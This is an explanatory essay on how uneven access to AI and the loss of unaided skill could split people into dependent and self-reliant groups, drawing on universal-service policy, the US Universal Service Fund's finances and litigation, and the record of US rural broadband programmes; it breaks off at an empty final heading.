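# Uneven access to AI, and who keeps the skills to work without it

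## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence now drafts letters, answers questions, writes software and interprets medical images. Most people use it through a company's internet service, which is much easier to get in some places, and for some people, than for others. People who rely on it may also stop practising the work it does for them, or never learn that work. Uneven access and fading skill are usually treated as separate topics, but both affect how well people can work when the service fails.

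Suppose two rural clinics, Easton and Weston, take chest X-rays to look for tuberculosis. Easton sends each image to an AI service, which scores how likely the patient is to have the disease. Weston does not use AI. One morning the AI service goes down for the day. Which clinic copes better?

The answer is Weston if it has someone who can read an X-ray, because she works through the day's images as usual while Easton's pile up. But Weston may lack both AI and a reader because it is poor and remote. In that case nobody there can interpret the images on any day, and the outage only brings Easton down to Weston's level until the evening. On every other day Easton's patients are better off. Easton may also have kept a reader of its own, and then the outage mostly just delays its work by some hours.

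All of these clinics are realistic. Vijayan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, put the number of radiologists at 1.9 per million people in low- and middle-income countries, against 97.9 in high-income ones. (They work for Qure.ai, which sells X-ray software, and so have an interest in the gap.) The World Health Organization has accepted since 2021 that software may replace human readers when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis, and WHO (2025) kept that recommendation. So some clinics will have AI and no reader by design. Others fall in between, such as the outlying emergency departments described in the case report *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, where general practitioners cover urgent shifts and the radiologists all work at the central hospital.

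The question is whether uneven access to AI and the loss of unaided skill would together divide populations into people who depend on AI and people who can manage without it. If so, it matters who ends up in each group, how each group would fare when the service stops, and what the division would mean for democratic control of AI and for the duties of the companies that provide it.

### How people get AI

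An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Running a big one takes specialised chips with a lot of memory, so companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers in data centres and sell access to them. When a nurse at Easton submits an image, her computer sends it over the internet to a data centre that may be on another continent, where the model processes it and returns the result. The service stops if the clinic loses power, a cable is severed, the provider has a fault or the bill goes unpaid.

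Two people who both say they use AI may be using quite different things, depending on what they pay. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as of early December 2026 people who pay nothing can send unlimited everyday text messages to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, but face separate caps on data analysis, file uploads and image creation. In some countries they may also see advertisements. Anthropic's free plan excludes its Fable models, the best it offers to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that subscribers to the most expensive plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on these models, while people on the cheaper Pro plan pay for every use on top of their subscription.

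Businesses and software developers usually pay by volume, and the unit is the token. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The ratio differs in other languages, which means that the same note can cost more to process in one language than in another. Providers charge for input tokens (what the customer sends) and, at a higher rate, for output tokens (what the model produces). Output includes reasoning tokens, the working that some models generate before they answer and that never appears in the answer itself. OpenAI bills for those as well, so a one-line reply can carry a larger charge than its length suggests. Leaving aside a discount for repeated input, OpenAI calculates the charge like this:

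charge = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

Suppose Easton also uses a language model to summarise patient files. A 3,000-word file comes to about 4,000 input tokens. The summary is 300 words, or 400 tokens, and the model also generates 1,600 reasoning tokens, for a total of 2,000 output tokens. In OpenAI's September 2026 price list, its flagship GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. One summary would cost 14 cents, 4 for the input and 10 for the output. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the same family, cost a hundredth as much at both rates, or about a seventh of a cent per summary. Summarising 100 files a day for 250 working days a year would cost $3,500 with Astra and $35 with Luna.

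This calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which OpenAI warns they may not, and it doesn't account for whether the cheaper summary is good enough. Software made only for X-rays is often priced per image or sold under a flat licence. Still, many clinics could afford $35 but not $3,500.

People can also run AI themselves. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up the model), which anyone can download and use without going through a provider. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, put the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks in October.

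Those lags describe the best open models of any size, though, and few people own a machine that can run the largest. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, needs a server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chips in its 8-bit form, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Google's Gemma 4 is a family of smaller downloadable models. The smallest version takes up about one gigabyte of memory on a phone and the largest about 70 gigabytes at full precision, and the larger ones are generally more capable but cost more to run. The two smallest work completely offline on phones, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. The lag in real use is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small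 models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

A local model works without an internet connection, but whoever owns the machine has to keep everything else running. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital that ran fracture-detection software on a server in its own building and still lost access to it on about 16 days of a study. The causes were failed hard drives, accidental server shutdowns and trouble with the hospital firewall. A rural clinic with no technician would be unlikely to do better.

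### Availability, adoption and access

Using AI therefore takes a connection (at least once, to download a model), a device, money and some know-how. AI is *available* in a place if people there could get the service, whether or not anyone buys it. People have *access* if it is available and they have the device, money and know-how to use it. *Adoption* means that people use it.

Suppose a fast internet line reaches Weston's village and the X-ray software is on sale there. The service is available, but the clinic has no access to it, because Weston's X-ray machine still uses film, the software needs a digital image, and the clinic cannot afford a new machine. A pharmacist across the road has a good laptop, enough money and a fair idea of how chatbots work, but she does not care for them and never uses one. She has access but has not adopted the service. A survey that counted users would record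 both the clinic and the pharmacist as non-users, although a subsidy might help the clinic and make no difference to her. Universal service programmes, through which governments try to guarantee everyone a basic service at an affordable price, have to decide which of these gaps they mean to close.

Access to AI also varies. A small model on a phone, a free chatbot with a cap on uploads and a subscription that includes the strongest model all count as access, but they will not all do the same jobs. So it helps to ask which AI tools someone can use, and for which task.

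Access to AI includes knowing how to use it, which means being able to put a request clearly, supply the right material and notice a bad answer. Doing the task without AI is a separate skill, but the two overlap. A nurse who cannot read an X-ray, for example, will struggle to notice when the software has misread one.

### Who can do the work without it

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes this distinction for doctors who use diagnostic software and adds *mis-skilling*, where a doctor absorbs the software's mistakes into later reasoning.

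"Deskilling" has an older meaning that can cause confusion. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first defines it as a fall in the level of skill that a task requires, then discusses the erosion of doctors' own reasoning. The first can happen without the second. If software lets a nurse do screening that once took a radiologist, the task requires less skill, but nobody has necessarily forgotten anything. Coping with an outage depends on what the people on duty can still do.

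The distinction between losing a skill and never gaining it matters. A radiologist who is out of practice can brush up, but a trainee who always had the software's answer in front of her may have to start from the beginning. A clinic may not notice this for years, because the older staff can cover until they retire. Experiments have begun to measure how much of each effect AI causes.

Skill and access divide people into three groups for any given task. *Self-reliant* people can do the task to an acceptable standard without AI, whether or not they normally use it. *Dependent* people have access to AI but could not do the task to that standard without it. *Excluded* people have neither the access nor the skill.

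| | Can do the task without AI | Cannot do the task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to AI | Self-reliant | Dependent |
| Has no access to AI | Self-reliant | Excluded |

Non-users of AI are not always self-reliant, and users are not always dependent. Weston without a reader uses no AI and is excluded. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports on a real hospital whose system for finding broken ribs on X-rays failed on 27 April 2023, after its graphics processors were overloaded, and stayed down for 14 days. The hospital took 3,610 X-ray examinations in that time. The software had been running alongside the radiologists' normal work, and their reports remained available throughout, so in the terms above the hospital used AI and was self-reliant.

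A person can belong to different groups for different tasks. A radiographer may be self-reliant at taking X-rays, dependent when interpreting them, and excluded from a third task for which her clinic has neither software nor training. Anyone who claims that a country is dividing into dependent and self-reliant people needs to specify the tasks.

Whether someone counts as self-reliant also depends on the "acceptable standard", which somebody sets and can change. For a test that identifies who needs further examination for tuberculosis, WHO asks for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%, as Vijayan and colleagues note. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A reader who flags 85 of every 100 people with tuberculosis is self-reliant under a sensitivity standard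 of 80%. If software then makes 90% routine and the health ministry raises the standard to match, she becomes dependent on the software without getting worse at her job. The change may be progress, since more patients get a diagnosis, but it leaves the clinic with nobody who meets the standard when the software fails.

The last term is *fallback*, meaning the people, tools and procedures that take over when AI is unavailable. A fallback belongs to an organisation and skill to a person, so either can exist without the other. Easton could cope without employing anyone who reads X-rays if it had an arrangement with a radiologist in the city and a way to send him the images. Some fallbacks are the old routine. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a trial of fracture-detection software, directs staff to follow standard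 care whenever the software or the network is down, and to log each instance centrally. That works because standard care without AI is still in use there. Fertility clinics that rely on AI over the internet may have to time a treatment step on the day of an outage, and *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends that they document manual procedures for doing so.

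A written procedure is a fallback only if someone can carry it out. That takes a skilled reader who is on shift, has time to read a full day's images on top of her other work, and can open them when the network is down.

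## Universal service: what is guaranteed, to whom, and who pays

Governments have faced uneven access before, with telephones, electricity and the internet. Their main answer in communications is *universal service*, a public commitment that everyone can get a basic service of set quality at an affordable price, wherever they live.

That wording leaves a lot undefined. Suppose a government promises universal internet service to Weston's village. A line too slow to send an X-ray would satisfy the promise, and so would a fast satellite link at $300 a month. The villagers can't know what to expect until somebody decides which service the promise covers, how good it must be, what it may cost, who qualifies, who has to provide it and who pays.

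In the United States most of the answers come from section 254 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It covers telecommunications services, at a level that the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), updates as technology changes. Rural customers should get quality and prices "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. The FCC runs four programmes on this basis, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund and Related FCC Broadband Programs* (2026) gives their spending for 2024:

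- High Cost, which pays carriers that serve expensive areas: $4.5 billion
- E-Rate, which cuts the bills of schools and libraries: $2.6 billion
- Lifeline, which gives poor households a discount, usually $9.25 a month: $0.9 billion
- Rural Health Care, which cuts the phone and internet bills of rural clinics and hospitals: $0.5 billion

Weston might qualify for the last of these, though it would still have to pay for a digital X-ray machine. Under the newer High Cost schemes, carriers that choose to take the subsidy must accept targets for building lines. The money comes from a levy on telecommunications carriers, paid into the Universal Service Fund.

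Many other countries do something similar. The Digital Regulation Platform's *Access for All* (2025) counts 95 countries whose universal service policies included broadband in 2020, up from 42 in 2010. Their funds usually take a percentage of operators' revenue too, and are often topped up from licence fees, radio spectrum auctions or the government's budget.

Universal service is easily confused with *common carriage*, which is a duty to serve all comers on equal terms. A railway that is a common carrier can't take one farmer's grain and refuse his neighbour's, but it has no duty to lay track to their village. Universal service is also separate from public ownership, since a state telephone company can leave villages without lines while a private one has a duty to connect them. It also differs from a legal right, which lets a person who goes without service sue. Several countries have declared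 internet access a right, but a declaration doesn't by itself fund any cable, and a government can subsidise rural lines for decades without giving any household a legal claim to one.

### From a slogan to a statute

Theodore Vail, who returned as president of the telephone company AT&T in 1907, made the phrase famous with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". AT&T's Bell patents had expired in the 1890s, and thousands of independent companies had set up rival networks, many of which did not connect with Bell's. A shopkeeper who wanted to hear from all his customers might have to pay for two telephones. The historian Milton Mueller has argued that by "universal" Vail mainly meant a single interconnected system, through which any subscriber could reach any other. AT&T would run it as a monopoly and accept regulation in exchange. The idea that universal service should also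 mean subsidised telephones for people who could not pay their way came to dominate later.

Universal electricity service in the United States relied mostly on government loans, without a levy on other customers. In the mid-1930s roughly one American farm in ten had mains electricity, against about nine in ten homes in towns, because power companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few customers. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, and Congress established it in law the next year. It mostly made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned, and the cooperatives built the lines. By the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power, although recovering farm incomes probably helped. Loans could work because the main obstacle was the one-off cost of construction, and once the lines were up the members could generally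 cover the running costs. Congress extended the loans to rural telephones in 1949.

The Communications Act of 1934 set the goal for telephones by creating the FCC to make communications available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", at reasonable charges. The Act did not set up a fund. The FCC and state regulators instead used their control over AT&T's prices, as the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) recounts. They set long-distance rates above cost to keep local rates low, and business and urban rates above cost to keep household and rural rates low. A New York brokerage that made many long-distance calls was in effect paying part of the phone bills of homeowners in Fishkill, a small town up the Hudson. Explicit payments began only in the 1980s, starting with charges on long-distance carriers and the Lifeline discount.

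Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996, and in section 254 it replaced the hidden subsidies with open ones.

### Why the market leaves gaps, and why hidden subsidies stop working

Most of the cost of a network is fixed. If a kilometre of cable costs $20,000 to lay and passes 40 homes, the cost is $500 per home. If it passes only two, the cost is $10,000 per home, and hardly anyone there will pay enough to cover it. Carriers also prefer business customers to schools and households, because businesses will pay more for the same service.

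A second argument for subsidy is that people who already have a phone benefit when others join. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs of possible callers, and an eleventh adds ten more. The newcomer weighs the price against her own gain and ignores what the other ten gain from being able to reach her. Some people will therefore stay off the network even though the total benefit of connecting them would exceed the cost. Economists call this a network externality, and it gives existing subscribers a selfish reason to subsidise new ones. The argument is easy to overstate, since most pairs of subscribers never want to talk. The subsidy also does no good if it goes to people who would have joined anyway.

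Cross-subsidy worked while one company had all the customers. Suppose a phone monopoly has 900 town customers who cost $20 a month each to serve and 100 country customers who cost $70. Its total cost is $25,000, so it breaks even at a uniform price of $25, with each town customer overpaying by $5. If a rival enters that serves only the town and charges $22, and half the town customers switch, the old company has 550 customers and costs of $16,000, so it must charge about $29 to break even. That drives more town customers away, and the price rises again. Eventually only the country customers are left, with no town customers to cover part of their $70 cost.

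An explicit levy avoids this problem. Suppose every company must pay $5 a month into a fund for each town customer, and the fund pays $45 a month towards each country customer. Payments into and out of the fund both total $4,500 a month. The rival can still compete by being more efficient, but it can no longer win customers just by avoiding the cost of serving the countryside.

This works only if every company competing for the town customers pays the levy. If customers can switch to a substitute that the levy does not cover, the original problem returns, which is roughly what has happened to the American fund.

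### How the US levy works

Each quarter the FCC sets the *contribution factor*, the percentage of their interstate and international telecommunications revenue that carriers must pay. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) gives the calculation for that quarter.

The four programmes needed $2,086 million, and administration another $66 million. Corrections from earlier periods took off $149 million, leaving $2,003 million to raise. Carriers expected to collect $7,222 million in revenue. That figure includes the money they charge customers to recover the levy itself, so the FCC subtracts the levy first, to avoid a fee on the fee. It then takes off 1% for contributions that never arrive:

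contribution base = ($7.222 billion − $2.003 billion) × 0.99 = $5.167 billion

contribution factor = $2.003 billion ÷ $5.167 billion = 38.77%, rounded up to 38.8%

A carrier with $100 million of revenue owes about $28 million rather than $38.8 million, because its bill gets a discount of about 27.8%, again to remove the fee on the fee. The Supreme Court's illustration, in which a 25% factor costs such a carrier $25 million, omits this discount. Carriers may pass the cost on to customers, up to the full 38.8% of the interstate charges on a bill, so $10 of interstate calls can carry a fee of $3.88.

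The contribution factor was 17.9% in the spring quarter of 2016 and had roughly doubled, to 37.0%, ten years later, mostly because the revenue it applies to shrank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026), annual payments from the fund stayed fairly level from 2016 to 2025, while the voice revenue that carriers pay on fell. The formula magnifies the effect of falling revenue because the FCC subtracts the levy from revenue before calculating the factor. To raise $2.00 billion with a factor of 17.9%, carriers would need about $13.3 billion of revenue in the quarter. If that revenue halved, the factor would rise to about 43.5%, well over double. A higher fee on phone calls presumably also gives some customers another reason to use a messaging app.

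The contribution factor has risen faster since the middle of 2026. It reached 42.0% for the fourth quarter, and on 25 November the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), which runs the fund for the FCC, announced a proposed factor of 48.3% for the first quarter of 2027. The proposed factor takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days of its notice. Neenan (2026) notes in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that this is the third record in a row.

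Falling revenue probably doesn't explain all of the latest rise in the contribution factor, from 42.0% to 48.3%. USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $6.91 billion, 4% less than the quarter before. At that revenue, a 42.0% factor means the fund needed about $2.03 billion. If the need stayed the same, revenue would have to fall to around $6.3 billion, or 9% in a single quarter, to produce a 48.3% factor. More likely the amount to be raised went up too. One-off credits can also change the factor substantially. In the third quarter, the FCC used $125 million of unspent money to reduce what it had to collect for schools and libraries. Without that, the factor would have been about 42% instead of 38.8%. The ten-year trend is therefore better evidence of the fund's trouble than any one quarter.

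The Universal Service Fund increasingly pays for broadband but collects nothing on broadband revenue. Section 254 obliges only telecommunications carriers to contribute, and US law treats those as common carriers. The FCC has tried several times to put broadband providers in that category, and a court struck down its latest attempt. The FCC can also require contributions from other providers of telecommunications when the public interest requires it, and in 2006 it used this power to include companies that carry phone calls over the internet. The limits of that power are unsettled.

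Congress could change the law to charge broadband providers, which would raise broadband bills but lower the rate on everyone else. It could also charge the large online services, as phone companies want, though the services' owners say they already spend heavily on network infrastructure. General taxation would spread the cost most widely and give Congress more control, but the money would depend on yearly budget negotiations, and rural carriers plan their investments over much longer periods. Spectrum auctions could also raise money, but only irregularly.

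### The fund in court

The fund has also survived a constitutional challenge. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, objected to the 25.2% factor for early 2022, arguing that Congress may not give away its power to make laws. It said that the contributions are taxes, and that Congress must set a numerical rate or cap for a tax. Section 254 sets neither. Consumers' Research also complained that the FCC had in turn handed its power to USAC, a private company.

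In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, relied on the requirement that contributions be "sufficient" for the programmes, which she read to mean that the FCC may not collect less or more than they need. The law also limits that need by specifying who may benefit and restricting support to services that are essential, affordable and widely used. The majority found that USAC only makes recommendations and that the FCC decides. Justice Gorsuch, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, insisted on a numerical limit.

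The ceiling the majority found limits the money raised, not the percentage, so the factor can legally keep rising as revenue shrinks.

USAC itself is now in more doubt. On 15 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Consumers’ Research v. FCC* (2026) that the FCC broke a different statute, the Government Corporation Control Act, when it set up USAC without specific permission from Congress. The court cancelled the factor for the fourth quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, say the decision directly affects only that factor, but its reasoning undercuts USAC, which has run the fund for nearly 30 years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. Congress could presumably fix the defect by authorising USAC.

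### The European proposal

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*, it would replace the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, which contains the EU's current universal service rules. The Commission's *Supporting digital connectivity with simpler rules* (2026) presents the proposal as a way to help operators invest in modern fibre and mobile networks. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it before it can become law.

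The guarantee would cover "adequate" internet access and voice service at a fixed location, which Cullen International, a regulatory consultancy, describes as a reduction in scope. The aims of availability, affordability and social inclusion would stay. Everyone would have a right to affordable service, with particular attention to people on low incomes or with disabilities, according to Wired-Gov's *EU Commission Announces Digital Networks Act Proposal*. JD Supra's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* says adequacy would depend on the minimum bandwidth that most consumers have, with guidance from BEREC, the body of national telecoms regulators. The Commission could also issue binding rules on adequacy and affordability. Governments would have less room than the FCC to designate particular companies as providers or to fund the service from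 a levy on the industry.

Because the minimum is tied to what most people have, it rises automatically as networks improve, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a connection much better than the ordinary. The 2018 code also lists everyday uses that an adequate connection must support, including email, online banking, job hunting and video calls. AI is not on the list, though a text chatbot would work on any connection that can handle a video call.

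### Would AI fit?

Guaranteeing people AI itself is harder than guaranteeing them a connection on which they can use it, which is an ordinary universal service problem. The tests in section 254 are useful here. The FCC has to consider whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, whether a substantial majority of households already subscribe to it, whether carriers are deploying it in public networks, and whether it can be affordable.

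Whether AI is essential depends on the task. There is a good case that X-ray software is essential to public health in a clinic with no radiologist. The case for a general chatbot is weaker, at least where people have other sources of help.

The majority test is a sensible guard against subsidising a fad, because households must first have chosen the service with their own money, but it would be awkward to apply to AI. It would delay support for people without access until most others had been served, and by then the gap in know-how might be wide. It is also unclear what subscribing would mean for a product that many people use free.

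AI companies are not telecommunications carriers, and their models are not part of a public telecommunications network. Under current law, that alone would probably rule out a subsidy for household AI.

Defining the service would be harder than changing its legal category, which Congress could do. Regulators can measure broadband in megabits per second, which works for almost any use, but AI has no comparable unit. Token counts don't measure the quality of the answers. The WHO thresholds for tuberculosis screening show that a standard is possible for a single well-studied task, but a general guarantee would need many such standards, revised whenever the models changed. Europe's approach of following what most consumers have might be more workable. For AI, that could mean guaranteeing roughly the capability of the model that most users get, though somebody would still have to test for it.

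AI also differs from phone service in what it costs to provide. Once the connection is in place, a request from Weston costs an AI company about as much to answer as one from the middle of London, so there is little need for an equivalent of the High Cost programme. The cost depends more on use, because every AI request takes computing time, while a phone line costs much the same whether its owner makes five calls or fifty. At September 2026 prices, Lifeline's $9.25 a month would pay for about 66 of Easton's file summaries on GPT-6 Astra, or about 6,600 on GPT-6 Luna. An AI allowance would therefore need a limit, and the choice of model would matter more than the size of the discount. Loans like those used for rural electrification would suit one-off costs, such as Weston's X-ray machine, better than the monthly bill.

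The network argument for subsidy, that existing users gain when others join, is also weaker for AI. Easton's nurse gains little when another clinic signs up for the same software, beyond whatever the provider learns from the extra images. The case for subsidising AI therefore has to rest mainly on fairness or on public benefits such as fewer untreated infections.

A levy on AI companies' sales to fund universal service would at first have a growing base, unlike the one on phone calls, but people could avoid it in the same way. It would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves, and a high levy would encourage more people to switch to them. Proposals to charge the owners of data centres instead would cover some of that use, but not models running on laptops.

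The section 254 criteria do not cover whether people keep the ability to manage without the service. There was little reason to ask this about telephones. A successful AI programme would make excluded clinics dependent on AI, though they would still be better off. But if the subsidy covers the software and not a reader's salary, a clinic that still employs a reader has a reason to let her go.

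## What rural broadband programmes delivered

Since 2011 the United States has started four large programmes to spread broadband, each with a different way of spending its money. The Connect America Fund paid established phone companies to build lines, and the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund paid whoever would build them for the smallest subsidy. The Affordable Connectivity Program paid part of poor households' internet bills. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme gives money to the states, which choose the builders. Anyone designing a programme for AI would face many of the same choices.

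### The Connect America Fund

Until 2011 the high-cost part of the Universal Service Fund supported telephone networks, sometimes several in the same area. The FCC then created the Connect America Fund to pay one company per area to build a network that could carry broadband. In the largest part of the programme, the FCC used a cost model to set a subsidy and offered it to certain large phone companies. A company that accepted had to offer speeds of at least 10 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads, at a price "reasonably comparable" to city prices. In 2024 that meant no more than about $89 a month. The speed standard was modest, since a 10-megabyte X-ray from Weston would take about 80 seconds to send at 1 Mbps.

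The companies told the regulator which addresses they had reached, and USAC checked a random sample of these claims each year. It accepted screenshots of the company's website, customers' bills or internal emails as proof. USAC also required speed tests, but companies ran them only at the homes of active subscribers, so the tests could not detect addresses without service.

Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access*, checked whether four companies offered service at addresses they had certified as served. They sampled 409,268 of these addresses in 15 states. Their software entered each address into the companies' public websites and recorded the plans on offer. They weighted the data so that heavily sampled neighbourhoods did not skew the results.

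| Company | Certified addresses offered any service | Certified addresses offered the required speed |
|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink | 90% | 69% |
| Consolidated | 84% | 86% |
| Frontier | 71% | 15% |
| AT&T | 32% | 17% |
| All four | 55% | 33% |

Consolidated's second figure should not be higher than its first. The two were presumably calculated slightly differently, and nearly every address the company served probably met the standard. Frontier's 15% is probably too low, because the researchers counted plans with no guaranteed speed as failures, and more than half of its addresses were offered only such a plan. Some of those lines may reach 10 Mbps, but even if all of them did, the overall figure could not rise above 55%, the share of addresses with any service. Websites can also be wrong, and the rules let a company count an address that it could connect within ten business days. Still,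 a household that finds no service on sale at its address is unlikely to order any.

In eight of the nine states where the researchers studied AT&T, the share of addresses it actually served was lower in less densely populated areas. The fund was meant to reach homes that are expensive to connect, but AT&T seems to have connected the cheaper ones among them.

The price rules worked better. The four companies charged $30 to $55 a month for 10 Mbps, well under the ceiling. In a smaller comparison within the same census blocks, subsidised addresses had a better plan than unsubsidised neighbours served by the same company 27% of the time, and the typical improvement in speed was 75%. The programme therefore helped some households, but it paid out about $10 billion for 6.1 million locations, and on this evidence a large share of them got far less than the FCC paid for.

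### The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund

The FCC's next programme made companies compete for the subsidy in a *reverse auction*, in which the amount on offer falls each round. Suppose the FCC would pay up to $100 a month per home to connect Weston's village, and three companies want the contract. If one drops out at $80 and another at $60, the third wins at about $60, even if it would have accepted $45. The real auction covered the whole country at once under a single budget, and it favoured faster service, so a company that promised gigabit speeds (1,000 Mbps) could beat a rival that asked for less money but promised 25 Mbps.

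The FCC offered up to $16 billion over ten years for rural broadband. When the auction closed in November 2020, 180 bidders had agreed to serve 5.2 million homes and businesses for $9.2 billion. They promised gigabit speeds at about 85% of them.

Much of this then fell through. The FCC examined most winners' finances and engineering in detail only after the auction. The biggest winner, with $1.3 billion, was LTD Broadband, a small wireless company. In August 2022 the FCC rejected its application and that of SpaceX's satellite service Starlink, which had won $886 million. Other winners withdrew because building costs had risen or because they learned that parts of their areas were car parks or already had service. By the end of 2023 the FCC had approved only about $6 billion, for roughly 3.5 million locations, and some approved companies have defaulted since.

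A reverse auction picks the company with the lowest estimate of its costs, which may be the most efficient company or the one that underestimated its costs the most. The head start for gigabit service also rewarded bold promises. The penalties for defaulting were small. In 2023 the FCC proposed fines totalling about $8.8 million against 22 applicants. Residents lost more than the companies did, because other grant programmes often excluded areas that a company had already won. A village could wait two years for a network that nobody was going to build and miss out on other grants in the meantime.

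### The Affordable Connectivity Program

The Affordable Connectivity Program, which started at the end of 2021 with $14.2 billion from Congress, subsidised internet service and did not fund construction. It took up to $30 a month off an eligible household's bill, or up to $75 on tribal lands, and offered a one-off discount on a computer or tablet. Households with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line qualified, as did people in any of several other benefit programmes. By early 2024 more than 23 million households had enrolled, more than one in six in the country. Over half of them used the discount on a mobile plan rather than a home line.

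The main criticism was that the programme paid for many connections that people would have bought anyway. In an FCC survey, 68% of enrolled households said they had previously had no internet service or only an inconsistent one. About a third already had reliable service, so the discount helped them as extra income but didn't newly connect them.

The FCC stopped accepting applications in February 2024 as the money ran low, and Congress let the programme lapse that May. In an FCC survey, 77% of households had said that losing the discount would make them change their plan or drop it. Evidence on what they did is patchy, but providers reported smaller losses than the survey suggests. Charter, which had the most enrolled customers of any provider at about five million, lost 149,000 internet customers in the second quarter of 2024 and 110,000 in the third, and mostly blamed the lapse. These are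 net figures, so new customers offset some of the departures, and Charter also made cheap offers to keep people. The figures also don't show who moved to a slower plan, or who kept the internet and cut back on something else.

### BEAD: four and a half years to the first home

Congress created BEAD in November 2021 with $42.45 billion, more than four times what the Connect America Fund had paid out. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. Each state had to write a plan, let companies and local governments challenge its map of unserved homes, hold a competition among builders and get federal approval along the way. NTIA announced each state's share in June 2023. By early 2025 it had approved three states' final plans, and more than a dozen others had begun taking grant applications.

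NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (June 2025) stopped states from favouring fibre-optic cable and required them to give heavy weight to the lowest cost, cancel their provisional awards and run the competition again. By then, more than 40 states had begun taking applications, according to Neenan's *2025 Was a Year of More BEAD Turmoil* (2025). Michigan, which had received 392, started over.

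The first BEAD-funded equipment went live on 1 May 2026, on a wireless tower in Louisiana. *First BEAD-Funded Equipment Deployed in Louisiana, State Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 104 homes and businesses could then sign up, but none had yet done so. The first home was connected on 14 May, near Ogallala, Nebraska. *Revised BEAD Program Connects its First Location* (Free State Foundation, 2026) puts that at 1,641 days after the law funding BEAD was signed.

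Whether the new rules sped things up is disputed. NTIA credits them for the Nebraska connection, which uses a wireless tower instead of fibre. Louisiana's timeline in Inside Towers' *Nextlink Claims First Activation of BEAD Tower* gives this some support, since the state went from federal approval to a live tower in under six months. But Louisiana was one of the three states whose plans NTIA had approved, under the old rules, in January 2025. At the same pace, it might have had a tower running that summer. Fibre takes longer to build than wireless, so this comparison somewhat overstates the delay, but the restart clearly set the leading states back by months. The effect on the other states is harder to judge, since some might have been slow under any rules.

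In *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026), NTIA put the savings from the restart at $21 billion, about half of the programme's funding. ACLP, a research institute at New York Law School, added up the plans of 49 states, Washington, DC and three territories and found $18.3 billion going to 3.58 million locations, or about $5,100 each. Fibre will serve 65% of the locations, low-orbit satellites will serve 20%, and fixed wireless (a radio link from a tower to a building) will serve much of the rest.

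In Michigan, satellite coverage costs the government much less than fibre, according to figures reported in Clark (2026), *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. SpaceX and Amazon will get about $36 million to cover some 24,000 locations, or $1,500 each. The other 174,000 locations, almost all of them on fibre, will cost about $5,100 each. The fibre cables should last for decades, and their owners can speed them up by changing the equipment at each end. A satellite shares its capacity among everyone beneath it, and the operator has to replace it every few years. Community Networks' *High Cost Of The "Bargain"* makes the critics' case that the new rules lowered quality standards and moved billions from locally owned fibre to satellite companies whose service is inadequate. Its publisher campaigns for local ownership of networks, so it would object in any case, but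 the difference in capacity is real. Satellite may still be the sensible choice for a single farmhouse ten miles from the next one.

NTIA approved the last of the 56 state and territory plans in August 2026. In Michigan, each signed contract gives the builder four years to finish most of the work.

### The extra round and the unspent $21 billion

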